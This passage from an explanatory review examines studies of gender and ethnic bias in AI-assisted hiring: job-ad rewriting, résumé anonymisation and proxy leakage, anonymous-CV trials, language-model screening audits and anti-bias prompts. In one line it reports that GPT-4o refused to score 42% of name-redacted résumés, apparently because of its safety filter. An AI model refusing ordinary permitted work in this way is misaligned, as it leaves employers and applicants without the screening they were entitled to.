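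The diversity score is the reward from step 3, so the system did slightly worse on what it was trained to improve. This makes it harder to attribute the gain for women to the training.

There was also hardly any gap between women and men to close. Women began 0.016 below men on this measure and ended 0.081 above them. (Both averages are well below 1 because a different group comes out ahead from one advertisement to the next, and random variation alone would produce some of that.)

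The impact ratio is also calculated in an unusual way. There is no applicant pool yet, so Korkmaz and colleagues treat the 50 closest candidates as the applicants and the top ten as those selected. Suppose the 50 are 40 men and 10 women, and the top ten are eight men and two women. A fifth of each group is selected, so the ratio for women is 1, even though women make up about a third of Workable's candidates and only a fifth of the 50. If a rewrite then replaces five of the women in the 50 with men and leaves the top ten unchanged, the women's selection rate doubles to 40% while the men's falls to 18%. Women now look favoured, although half of them have dropped out of the pool. Unlike the impact ratio, the diversity score would reflect that loss.

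The two measures also moved in opposite directions in a test on 50,000 online biographies. The diversity score improved slightly, but the ratio for women fell from 0.70 to 0.55 while the ratio for men rose from 0.89 to 0.97. Korkmaz and colleagues emphasise a third measure, which compares the share of women in the advertised occupation who made the list with the share of men in that occupation who did. The gap between these shares shrank in four of the five occupations, by 0.2 to 2.6 percentage points.

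Their remaining dataset comes from Hacker News, a technology forum. The profiles didn't record candidates' sex, so the researchers assigned it at random. The dataset therefore can't show whether replacing "maniacally focused on" with "dedicated to" attracts more women. The paper nevertheless presents before-and-after ratios for individual advertisements from this dataset as examples of edits that improve gender inclusivity.

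The thesis *Reducing Gender Bias in LinkedIn Job Ads* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Its rewriter was designed to produce neutral wording. In a simulation of LinkedIn's recommender, the rewritten advertisements reached a more gender-balanced audience while still going to relevant candidates. Some of the rewritten phrases were unnatural or meaningless. The main weakness is again the simulation, because LinkedIn's real system may respond to other things.

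### Friendlier wording, wider gaps

Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested language models as matchers. They told six open models to act as a recruitment agent and rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. Each candidate had only a gender or race label and no résumé. For gender, they used 20 agentic and 20 communal postings. For race, they wrote 20 pairs of postings. The postings in each pair had the same job title, but one was inclusive (equal-opportunity statements, structured interviews) and the other was exclusionary ("seamless cultural fit", a "polished professional style").

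| Wording | Average scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic | Women 6.72, men 6.85 | 0.13 in favour of men |
| Communal | Women 7.53, men 7.11 | 0.42 in favour of women |
| Exclusionary | Black 6.25, White 6.16 | 0.09 in favour of Black candidates |
| Inclusive | Black 8.45, White 7.16 | 1.29 in favour of Black candidates |

The gender gap reversed and roughly tripled, while the racial gap grew about fourteenfold in the same direction as before. Under inclusive wording, Hispanic (8.38) and Asian (8.26) candidates also scored more than a point above White candidates. Kitahara and Yamaguchi call this "prosocial overcorrection" and point out that US adverse-impact rules could apply to it whichever group it favours.

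They also conclude that exclusionary wording penalises non-White candidates, which is true only in the sense that those candidates' scores fell further than White candidates' did. Non-White candidates started with higher scores, and White candidates still had the lowest average. The results also varied widely between models. With exclusionary wording, Mistral scored non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones, and with inclusive wording Google's Gemma 3 scored them 2.03 points above. An employer that used the same inclusive rewrite with both models would fix the gap against non-White candidates in Mistral's scores but create one against White candidates in Gemma 3's.

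The gender result is a limited test of rewriting because the agentic and communal postings are for different jobs. The agentic ones are for jobs such as account executive and construction project manager, and the communal ones for jobs such as receptionist and early childhood assistant. When Kitahara and Yamaguchi removed the titles to check whether they were responsible, women's scores still rose by 0.69 points from agentic to communal descriptions, compared with 0.28 for men. But a description that mentions an "aggressive quota" or caring for young children reveals the job even without a title, and a model that associates childcare with women would produce the same pattern. A better test would describe the same job in two ways, as a rewriter does.

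The postings also use such wording far more often than real advertisements do. Seven of the 30 words (23%) in the account-executive posting are agentic, compared with about 1% in the advertisements that Gaucher and colleagues counted. The shift was statistically significant for women and not for men, but a claim of gender bias depends on the 0.56-point difference between the two shifts, and the paper reports no test of that difference.

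The race pairs do hold the job title constant, but many of the inclusive versions openly invite the groups that then score higher, with phrases such as "candidates of color" being "explicitly welcome". The model's task was to recommend a job to a person, and recommending an employer more warmly to someone that employer has invited isn't obviously wrong. This defence is weaker if a job board uses the score to decide who sees the posting, because a White candidate with the same blank profile would then be less likely to see it.

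In a second version of the experiment, the models played the job seeker and rated their own interest. The gender effect disappeared, with female personas rating their interest at 8.35 for agentic postings and 8.47 for communal ones. Black personas rated their interest 0.54 points lower than White personas did under exclusionary wording and 0.37 points higher under inclusive wording, so in this version the racial gap did reverse and became somewhat smaller. These scores show how a model plays a role, and Kitahara and Yamaguchi warn against treating them as predictions of what people would do.

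All six models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the leading commercial models may behave differently. The bare profiles probably exaggerate the gaps. As in the 2011 experiments, no posting had a neutral version, which might have shown hardly any gender gap.

### Randomised trials of AI-written posts

No randomised trial seems to have tested model-debiased English advertisements in a live matching system. The nearest large experiment tested AI drafting in general. Wiles and Horton (2024), in *More, but Worse*, studied an online market for remote work. In June and July 2023, the market randomly offered some of its 181,962 new employers a first draft of their job post, written by a language model. The employer described the job in a sentence or two, and the model returned a full post with a list of skills.

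Three-quarters of the employers offered a draft accepted it, and most of them changed little in it. Employers offered a draft were more likely to publish a post than those in the control group (30% against 25%) and spent about four and a half minutes on it instead of eight. Their posts drew about 5% more applications per post. But 15.7% of their posts led to a hire, compared with 19.2% in the control group, and the share of all employers who hired someone was about 5% in both groups.

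Part of the lower hiring rate arose because easy drafting brought in employers who were less serious about hiring, and they invited and interviewed fewer people. In a later version of the paper, *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton (2025) estimate that the losses per post, including job seekers' wasted time, were six times the value of the time employers saved. A long post was a sign of a serious employer before AI drafting, but not afterwards. Neutral wording could lose its value as a signal in the same way.

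The trial's main outcomes were posts, applications and hires, so it can't show whether AI drafting changed the share of women or minorities among applicants or hires. But it is relevant to matching, because Wiles and Horton compared the posts' embeddings, a kind of data that many recommenders use. Posts by employers who were offered a draft resembled other posts more closely, with an average cosine similarity of 0.767, compared with 0.753 for employers who weren't. The averages for individual posts ranged only from 0.67 to 0.81, so the difference is a tenth of that range.

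A recommender has less information for matching people to jobs when advertisements become more alike. MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* gives the example of a post that should have specified a programmer who knows Python and Julia and has at least four years' experience. The AI version might instead describe an experienced go-getter with a background in software engineering, which would match many more people but give much less indication of which of them can do the job.

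## Does removing names and gendered words from résumés make screening fairer?

Removing names from résumés makes screening fairer if the screener was treating people differently because of their names. It doesn't reliably hide an applicant's sex or ethnicity, because software can often infer both from the rest of the text. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether software then treats applicants differently. When people do the screening, hiding names has sometimes hurt the groups that employers hoped to help.

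### How weak cues add up

Leakage occurs when a protected trait can still be inferred from text after the explicit identifiers are removed. It happens through proxies, which are details, such as a hobby or a college, that let a reader guess the trait. Most proxies are weak evidence on their own. For example, an applicant who bakes or follows martial arts could easily be a man or a woman.

Several weak cues together can be strong evidence. When the cues are independent, Bayes' rule takes a simple form:

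odds after reading = odds before × ratio for cue 1 × ratio for cue 2 × ratio for cue 3

Each ratio measures how much more common the cue is among women than among men. Suppose a reader starts with even odds and finds three cues that are each twice as common among women. The odds become 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or an 89% chance that the applicant is a woman.

Few résumés will have cues that all suggest the same gender. If each cue appears in two-thirds of women's résumés and one-third of men's, a reader who goes with the majority of three cues will guess the gender correctly 74% of the time, rising to 88% with eleven cues. Real cues overlap, since someone who mentions ballet is also more likely to mention other kinds of dance, so the same accuracy takes more of them. But a résumé has hundreds of words, and deleting the name removes only the most obvious cue.

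### Early attempts to hide gender

Amazon's abandoned screening tool is the best-known case of a model using proxies. According to *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021), the tool learned from past hiring data that Amazon was more likely to hire men, and it rated men's résumés higher. It picked up on differences in the text, such as men's more frequent use of "executed" and "captured", even though it was not given applicants' sex as an input. The bias became public in 2018.

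Parasurama and Sedoc point out that this bias required both hiring data that favoured men and a model that could tell men's résumés from women's. Removing gendered text addresses only the second condition.

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, tested the removal of names and gendered words on 397,340 online biographies. They trained classifiers to guess each person's occupation from a biography without its opening sentence, which stated the occupation. Recruiting software does something similar when it searches the web for surgeons. The simplest classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified.

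The researchers then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". The gaps between men and women shrank, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. But the classifiers still tended to do worse on whichever sex was underrepresented in an occupation. Separate classifiers could still predict a person's sex correctly 65.5% or 68.2% of the time, depending on their design, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers had balanced the sexes within each occupation, so these classifiers weren't relying only on differences in the jobs women and men hold.

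The short deletion list left in "husband", "mother" and "women", and one occupation classifier gave more weight to "women" after the pronouns were removed. A longer list would catch those words, but so many others correlated weakly with gender that De-Arteaga and colleagues judged it infeasible to delete them all. They compare the problem to orchestra auditions behind a curtain, where the sound of a candidate's shoes can still reveal their sex.

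Parasurama and Sedoc tried the longer list. They started with 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US technology firms and matched 174,000 men with 174,000 women who had similar skills, education and experience. They then removed more and more text and measured how well a classifier could still tell the sexes apart. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that the classifier correctly tells which is which when given one man's résumé and one woman's, each chosen at random. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

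| Text removed | Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word counts | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word counts | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words such as "waitress" | Word counts | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word counts | 0.75 |
| The same text | BigBird, a language model | 0.82 |
| Also the 10,000 most revealing features | BigBird | 0.72 |
| Also the 20,000 most revealing features | BigBird | 0.64 |
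| Also the 40,000 most revealing features | BigBird | 0.54 |

Switching to a better classifier undid more than half of the improvement from deleting names, gendered words and hobbies. BigBird dates from 2020, so a current model may be able to infer gender from résumés that seemed anonymous when tested with software of that time. The words that most strongly indicated gender to BigBird included "scout" and "sergeant" for men, and "ballet" and "Wellesley", a women's college, for women. A college's name can also bias a screening model directly. Among adverbs, "aggressively" indicated men and "collaboratively" indicated women, consistent with the agentic and communal word lists.

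To test how hiding gender affected screening, Parasurama and Sedoc trained a second model to predict which applicants the firms had called back. Its performance deteriorated only after the AUROC for predicting gender fell to about 0.7, and the model was useless by the time gender was almost completely hidden.

This trade-off is less certain than it looks. The researchers did not retrain the gender classifier after each deletion. A retrained one could have learned to use the remaining text, so the table probably understates leakage. They do not seem to have retrained the screening model either, which would exaggerate the drop in performance. They measured performance as agreement with the firms' past decisions, so if some of those decisions were biased, part of the drop came from the model reproducing that bias less often.

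### A neutral word that pointed to women

People wrote the text in these studies. Language models now write and reformat résumés, and they can add cues that were not in the applicant's own information. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) tested this in German in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*.

The researchers started with 30 profiles from a job-matching questionnaire, which listed skills and preferences but no name, sex or age. They paired every profile with 40 names, ten for each combination of male or female and German or Turkish. ChatGPT (running GPT-4o-mini), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3 then wrote a résumé for each of the 1,200 pairs. Since every profile appeared under all 40 names, any consistent difference between the men's and women's résumés had to come from the name's effect on the model.

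Next, the researchers deleted the personal details and any other mention of the applicant's name from the résumés. German job titles often show a person's sex, so they also changed "Beraterin" (female consultant) to "Berater", and replaced both "Kaufmann" and "Kauffrau" (salesman and saleswoman) with "Kauf-mann/-frau". Probably few employers edit résumés this thoroughly.

Finally, they trained a simple classifier on word frequencies to guess whether the name had been male or female. They tested it on résumés from profiles it had not seen and repeated the process 30 times with different divisions of the data. These are the averages, with a random guess scoring 0.5:

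| Model that wrote the résumés | Accuracy, gender | AUROC, gender | Words the gender classifier used | Accuracy, ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.825 | 0.900 | 4.9 | 0.500 |
| Gemini | 0.877 | 0.915 | 6.9 | 0.521 |
| Qwen 3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.670 | 0.754 | 11.0 | 0.500 |

The classifier needed only a few words. The most revealing was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which pointed to a woman in all 30 rounds for all three models. "Fach-mann/-frau", which combines the words for a male and a female specialist, pointed to a man in ChatGPT's résumés, as did the informal "Profi" in Gemini's.

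The models probably wrote "Fachmann" for men but, for women, often used the inclusive "Fachkraft" instead of "Fachfrau". The cleaning merged "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau" but left "Fachkraft" alone, so the choice between the merged word and "Fachkraft" still revealed the name. Merging all three would remove this cue, but an employer would first have to discover it. The classifier was also designed to use as few words as possible, so other words might replace this cue.

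These résumés could easily have passed a check for biased wording. Leininger and colleagues compared them with standard lists of agentic and communal words and found no difference between men and women that held across the model families. Qwen did show a hint of stereotyping, since "Sport" and "ergebnisorientiert" (results-oriented) pointed to men.

The models could barely recover ethnicity. The highest accuracy was 0.566, from the largest Qwen. But the German and Turkish versions of the résumés differed only in the name. A real Turkish-German applicant might also list a Turkish school or volunteer work at a mosque, which could make their ethnicity easier to infer.

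A model can't respond to a name it isn't given. Leininger and colleagues suggest that applicants leave their names out of the prompt when they ask a model to write a résumé. For the same reason, an employer that uses a model to summarise or reformat applications should remove the names first. Removing them prevents the model from adding its own cues but leaves in any that the applicant wrote.

Nobody screened these résumés. Leininger and colleagues describe leakage as a prerequisite for downstream bias, not direct evidence of it.

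### Languages, hobbies and who gets shortlisted

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested decisions as well as leakage. They collected 100 job descriptions in Singapore and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a résumé for each. Every résumé had small weaknesses, such as a missing secondary skill, so that its score could rise or fall.

The researchers then added a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to suggest that the applicant was a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. One version for an Indian woman mentioned Bharatanatyam, a classical Indian dance. With five versions for each of the eight groups, plus the original, there were 41 résumés per job and 4,100 in total, none of which contained a name.

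The tested models recovered both traits almost perfectly, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) above 0.9. For Gemini 3 Flash, the cues to gender accumulated much as in the Bayes example. Its F1 score for gender was 0.47 with only languages visible, 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. Languages alone, however, were enough to identify ethnicity.

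Eighteen models then judged the résumés in two tests. In one, they compared a résumé containing the added section with the original, and could declare a tie. In the other, they scored each résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group reached the top score for a job. The gap between the best- and worst-placed groups averaged 6.5 percentage points in the comparisons and 6.3 points in the top-score test. Chinese men most often came first, while Indian and Malay candidates tended to come last. In the top-score test, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups.

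A gap of 6.3 points matters more than it might seem, because groups reached the top score for only about 30% of jobs on average. If the rates ran from 27% to 33%, the ratio between them would be about 0.8, close to the four-fifths threshold. (The rates are shares of jobs rather than of applicants, so the rule doesn't strictly apply.)

The 18 models put the eight groups in a similar order, which is hard to attribute to chance, though chance alone would leave some gap between the highest and the lowest. The gap may also exist because some activities sound more useful than others. "Robotics Club" was one of the male cues, and a recruiter might reasonably value it.

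Tan and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains everything, because the order was similar in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. In a further test, they varied only the stated languages, and the Chinese version won most often in all four models. None of the jobs required a particular language, though Mandarin could still be an advantage in a country where about three-quarters of residents are Chinese.

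Tan and colleagues removed languages last, after every other cue had gone, so their test can't show whether an employer could solve the problem by deleting only the language line. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) addresses this by giving all 620 of its résumés the same language line, which listed only English. The résumés were for four professional jobs in Sydney. They differed only in a few sentences about community work, activities and interests, which suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Some cues were explicit and others were faint.

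Nine open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) named the intended background in 75.7% of cases, even though they had the option to say they couldn't tell. They were always right when the cues were explicit. With the faintest cues, the rate ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%, depending on the model. So deleting the language line would not make these résumés anonymous.

Yet the recovered background hardly affected the models' judgements. Chen and Xiao put any shared difference between minority and Anglo candidates' scores at less than 0.13 points out of 100. Most models shortlisted everyone, and the others showed gaps well within legal thresholds.

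These results are only partly reassuring. Every candidate met all of the mandatory requirements and 80–90% of the desirable ones, so few were near the borderline where a small bias could keep someone from getting an interview. If a model shortlists everyone, the test can't reveal a disparity in shortlisting. The order of the ethnic groups also changed unpredictably from model to model, so an average across models could hide opposite biases that cancel out.

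### When a test forbids ties

Chen and Xiao also showed that the rules of a test can create an apparent disparity. They asked nine models to compare pairs of résumés. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the models declared one in at least 94% of comparisons. When it forbade them, the models overwhelmingly chose whichever résumé came first. Under forced choice, minority résumés had a selection ratio of 0.39 compared with Anglo ones, which would normally suggest severe adverse impact, but the disparity vanished when the models could declare a tie.

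Some arithmetic shows how this can happen. In a head-to-head contest without ties, the two selection rates add up to 100%, so a ratio of 0.39 means roughly 28% for minority candidates and 72% for Anglo candidates. Suppose the model can declare a tie and does so in 94% of comparisons, while the other 6% still split 28 to 72. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, the minority candidates' rate is 48.7%, the Anglo candidates' is 51.3%, and the ratio is 0.95. The split in the comparisons the model decides is the same in both cases, so a forced choice shows which group the model favors but not how strongly.

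Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 spurious and attribute it to position and format. When forced to choose, for example, models usually picked a résumé with an additional section over one without it, and they most often picked one whose section had no ethnic cues. But if each pair appears in both orders, position can't be the whole explanation, because a model that always picks the first résumé would choose each candidate half the time. A weak preference for the Anglo résumés may remain.

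That preference could still matter when an employer must choose between two equal candidates for one interview slot. Software that breaks every such tie in the same direction would produce a disparity. But for an employer that interviews everyone above a threshold, the forced-choice ratio would be badly misleading.

Forced choice probably also explains why the order of the candidates had such an extreme effect on one model in *Who Gets the Callback?*.

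### Redacting only the name

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* tested how a candidate's first name affects the score a model gives. The researchers converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format and presented each one under 12 male and 12 female first names, always with the surname Sato. Five models scored the candidates from 1 to 10. On average, they gave women's names 0.162 points more than men's.

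A privacy filter then replaced each name with a placeholder. In the analysis comparing named and redacted résumés, women's advantage was 0.139 points with names visible, and redaction reduced it by 0.135 points, or about 97%.

The design guaranteed this result because the male and female versions differed only in the name. Redaction made them identical, so any remaining difference was noise, as the paper notes. The experiment is good evidence that the models were reacting to names, but it can't show whether a real woman's résumé would still reveal her sex after redaction. Her résumé might mention a women's university or a career break, and the standard Japanese form includes a photograph, which a text filter would leave in place.

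When résumés were redacted with a placeholder, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of them, apparently because of its safety filter, so the redaction results cover only the other four models. An employer that introduces name redaction could find that its screening tool no longer scores many applicants.

### Why the results differ

The studies altered different parts of the résumé and measured different things.

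| Study | What differed between résumés | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leininger and colleagues | Words a model chose after seeing a male or female name | Recovery of gender | 67–88% accuracy in the main tests |
| Tan and colleagues | Languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies | Comparisons and top scores | Average gap of about 6 percentage points between groups |
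| Chen and Xiao | Sentences about community work and interests | Shortlisting and scores | Under 0.13 points out of 100 |
| *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* | Name only | Scores from 1 to 10 | 0.139 points in favour of women, nearly all removed by redaction |

The choice of measure probably explains much of the apparent conflict between the Singapore and Sydney results. Suppose a model scores in whole points and gives 100 Anglo candidates 90 each. Of 100 equally good minority candidates, it gives 87 a score of 90 and 13 a score of 89. The average gap is 0.13 points, which looks negligible. But if the employer interviews only those with the top score, 13% of the minority candidates miss out and the impact ratio is 0.87. If it interviews everyone who scores above 80, all 200 candidates get an interview.

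Chen and Xiao also calculated top-score rates, but the results were too imprecise to be useful. They had 20 base résumés where Tan and colleagues had 100, so they could have missed a gap of a few percentage points. Among the cues, Tan and colleagues varied languages, which Chen and Xiao held constant. Tan and colleagues' résumés also had deliberate weaknesses, which left more room for a model to prefer one candidate to another. The two teams also studied different labour markets, Singapore and Sydney, and used different sets of models.

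Names seem to affect scores more than hobbies do. The 0.139-point effect in the Japanese study is about 1.5% of its scale's range, more than ten times the limit that Chen and Xiao found. The comparison is rough, because one study concerns gender and the other ethnicity, but it suggests that employers should redact names before a model scores résumés, since this removes a known influence with little downside. The case for deleting everything that might hint at a person's background is weaker, because the evidence that such hints change decisions is mixed and the deleted text might include volunteer work relevant to the job.

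### When people screen anonymous applications

People can also infer identity from proxies. Tan and colleagues showed their résumés to 32 volunteers, who identified gender and ethnicity almost perfectly once they could see all the cues. Even so, trials with human recruiters have found that anonymising applications changes decisions, though not always in the intended direction.

France passed a law in 2006 requiring larger firms to use anonymous résumés but never enforced it. In 2009 the public employment service, Pôle Emploi, began a voluntary trial instead, which Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) evaluated in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials of social policy, summarises the design in *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*. Of the firms Pôle Emploi invited, 1,005 (62%) agreed to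 take part. For each vacancy, an agent picked suitable applicants, and the firm was randomly assigned to receive either their ordinary résumés or anonymous ones. The anonymous versions left out the name, address, sex, nationality, photograph, age, marital status and number of children.

The trial counted candidates as minority if they were immigrants, had immigrant parents or lived in deprived neighbourhoods. Their interview rate was 2.4 percentage points below that of other candidates with ordinary résumés, and 13 points below with anonymous ones. The gap in hiring rates also widened, by 3.7 points.

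The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, reported in *Anonymous CVs don't work* that minority candidates' chance of an interview fell from one in 10 to one in 22 when CVs were anonymised, while other candidates' chance rose from one in eight to one in six. On those rounded figures, the impact ratio fell from 0.8 to 0.27.

Behaghel and colleagues give two explanations. One is that firms chose whether to take part. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*, a later case study, describes the volunteers as more favourable to minority candidates than the firms that declined. A firm that discriminates against minorities has little reason to volunteer for a scheme that would stop it from doing so. The trial therefore can't show how a mandatory rule would affect such firms, and such a rule might help minority applicants there.

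The other explanation is that anonymity kept firms from making allowances for gaps in work history. Minority candidates in the trial had such gaps more often, and participating firms seem to have treated the gaps more leniently when they knew the candidate's background, perhaps because they knew that minority applicants find it harder to get work.

Whether anonymity made these firms less fair depends on which explanation matters more. If they had been favoring minority candidates over equally able applicants, hiding identity brought them closer to equal treatment, even though it reduced diversity. If they had been correctly allowing for setbacks that had little to do with ability, hiding identity made them misjudge candidates. The French government abandoned the policy in 2015, partly because of these results.

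*Going blind to see more clearly* (Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) found a smaller effect in the same direction in Australia. More than 2,100 public servants from 14 agencies each read 16 invented CVs for a senior post and shortlisted five. Some saw the CVs without names. The others saw the same CVs with names, and each CV had a man's name for half of this group and a woman's name for the other half.

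Reviewers were 2.9% more likely to shortlist a CV with a woman's name than the same CV with no name, and 3.2% less likely to shortlist it with a man's name. These seem to be relative changes. If so, 2.9% is about 0.9 percentage points, since five of the 16 candidates made each shortlist. The effect was much larger for the one Indigenous woman, whose CV reviewers were 22.2% more likely to shortlist when they could see who she was. She was the only minority candidate for whom the difference was statistically significant.

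The participants had volunteered and knew they were in a study, so they may have behaved better than usual. To check for this, Hiscox and colleagues ran a later survey, which found that participants' views on diversity were typical of staff at their level. Leaving out the few who might have guessed the study's purpose didn't change the results, but the shortlists still had no effect on anyone's career.

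Hiding identity can help where screeners are biased against a group. Hiscox and colleagues cite Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse's study of American orchestras, which found that auditions behind a screen made women 25–40% more likely to be selected. They also cite an earlier Australian experiment, in which employers discriminated against ethnic minorities applying for entry-level jobs. Anonymity removes a preference whichever group it favours, and in the Japanese study it removed an advantage for women.

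Even within the Australian public service, the effect varied by agency. Reviewers in some agencies showed no significant preference for women or minorities, while reviewers in one agency were 55.4% more likely to shortlist minority men when they could identify them. An employer therefore can't tell whom anonymous applications would help until it measures how its own screeners treat applications with names.

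## Can a screening model be made fair by instructing it or editing its internals?

Telling a screening model to ignore race and sex doesn't reliably make it fair. Anti-bias prompts have worked in simple tests but failed when the prompt also described a real company. Editing a model's internal representations of race and sex worked much better in one study, but that study edited only four models, all open models that anyone can download and modify. Employers also can't assume they know which groups a model favours, because audits have produced conflicting results.

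### Audits of unmodified models

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, treated screening as a search problem, in which embedding models picked out the résumés that best matched a job description. The models put Black men at a disadvantage in up to 100% of cases, as Wilson and Caliskan report. (A case is a statistical comparison between groups, so this doesn't mean that every Black man ranked below every White man.)

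Other audits found much smaller gaps. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) cites a large study by Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) that found racial and gender gaps of 1–2%.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the same counterfactual résumé test on 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. They built 24,024 pairs of applications to real US job postings, identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name, and asked each model whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen. They also compared men's and women's names in the same way on 13 of the models. The table shows some of the results, in percentage points.

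| Model | Released | Racial gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.1 in favour of White candidates | 1.9 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | Not significant | 5.8 in favour of women |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | July 2024 | 3.0 in favour of Black candidates | 0.8 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 1.0 in favour of Black candidates | 2.1 in favour of women |
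| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | Not significant | Not significant |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 1.6 in favour of Black candidates | 0.7 in favour of women |

None of the models released since 2024 significantly favoured White candidates or men. Gao and colleagues call this a reversal across model generations, but their only model from 2023 is GPT-3.5-turbo, and even for that model the evidence is mixed. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier audits of the same version of ChatGPT 3.5, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found none. So the results depend on the design of the test as well as the age of the model.

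Most of these gaps are also small in relative terms. Llama 3.1 passed about 42% of candidates, so its 3-point racial gap gives an impact ratio of about 0.93. But Claude 3 Haiku passed only 25%, so its 5.8-point gender gap gives men an impact ratio of about 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold.

### How a correction overshoots

Suppose an employer had found in 2023 that GPT-3.5-turbo passed Black candidates less often, and had closed the gap by adding two percentage points to their pass rate. If the employer later switched to Llama 3.1 and kept the adjustment, it would have widened a 3-point gap in favour of Black candidates to 5 points.

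Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training caused the reversal. This is the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested its effect more directly in *Monocultural Biases* by asking ten open models which of two candidates to interview, before and after post-training. On average, post-training shifted the models slightly towards Black candidates, but two models account for nearly all of that shift. This makes post-training a less convincing explanation for a reversal across the whole industry. Google's Gemma 3 went from a 7.1-point penalty for Black candidates to almost none, and IBM's Granite 4 went from a 6.5-point penalty to a 1-point advantage.

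Granite 4 also showed no preference between older and younger candidates before post-training, but had a 10-point bias against older ones afterwards. Eight of the ten models moved in that direction. As in other forced-choice tests, these figures may exaggerate the gaps.

A correction can also make one decision fairer and another less fair. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked older models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, whether to hire a candidate and what to pay. The models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but most of them offered women less money. Adding an instruction to uphold "diversity, equity, and inclusion" by evaluating everyone fairly didn't consistently reduce bias. A version of LLaMA 2 was up to three times as likely to hire women as men under one of the study's modified prompts.

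### Anti-bias prompts in realistic settings

Karvonen and Marks ran the most thorough test of anti-bias prompts in hiring. They took 111 real résumés from information technology, gave each one Black and White, male and female names, and asked models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions:

- a reminder that discrimination is illegal
- a stern warning against discriminating in either direction
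- a request to check for hidden assumptions
- a long statement of fair-hiring principles

With little else in the prompt, these instructions seemed to work. Averaged over the four, the racial gap was below 2 percentage points in almost every model. The researchers then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, job locations and a description of its culture from its public careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%.

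The table shows the average racial gap for three commercial models, calculated from the published results and rounded to whole percentage points. Every gap favours Black candidates.

| Prompt | Claude | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, yes or no | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| With Meta's culture description, yes or no | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| The same, with brief reasoning first | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| The same, with reasoning and a "top 10%" rule | 8 | 7 | 5 |

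(The first two rows are for Claude 4 Sonnet and the last two for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the Claude column mixes two models.)

Karvonen and Marks conclude that asking for reasoning removed the bias and that the selectivity rule brought it back. The Gemini results fit that conclusion well, but GPT-4o's gap never disappeared and hardly changed when they added the rule. Tan and colleagues, whose résumés suggested ethnicity through languages and hobbies, found that asking for an explanation tended to increase bias. Employers therefore can't rely on asking for reasoning to remove bias.

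The average gap reached about 12 points across all the tests and 15 under a single instruction. Gender gaps were usually smaller and favoured women. Although the stern warning explicitly forbade favouring historically disadvantaged groups, Gemini's interview rate was still 11 points higher for Black candidates than for White ones when the prompt included Meta's description.

The bias persisted at a similar size when Karvonen and Marks tested one possible explanation by deleting the passages praising diversity from Meta's description. They also found the bias with descriptions of General Motors and Palantir.

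Greater selectivity probably explains part of the change, because a model that accepts nearly everyone can't show much of a gap. Mistral Small, an open model, accepted 87% of candidates under the simple prompt and 40% with Meta's description. But selectivity can't explain all of it, because GPT-4o accepted only about three-quarters of candidates under the simple prompt and still showed almost no racial gap.

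A given gap in acceptance rates also matters more when the model accepts fewer applications. In one test with the "top 10%" rule, GPT-4o accepted 28 of 222 applications with Black names and 14 of 222 with White names. The gap is only 6 percentage points, but White candidates were accepted at half the rate of Black candidates, an impact ratio of 0.5.

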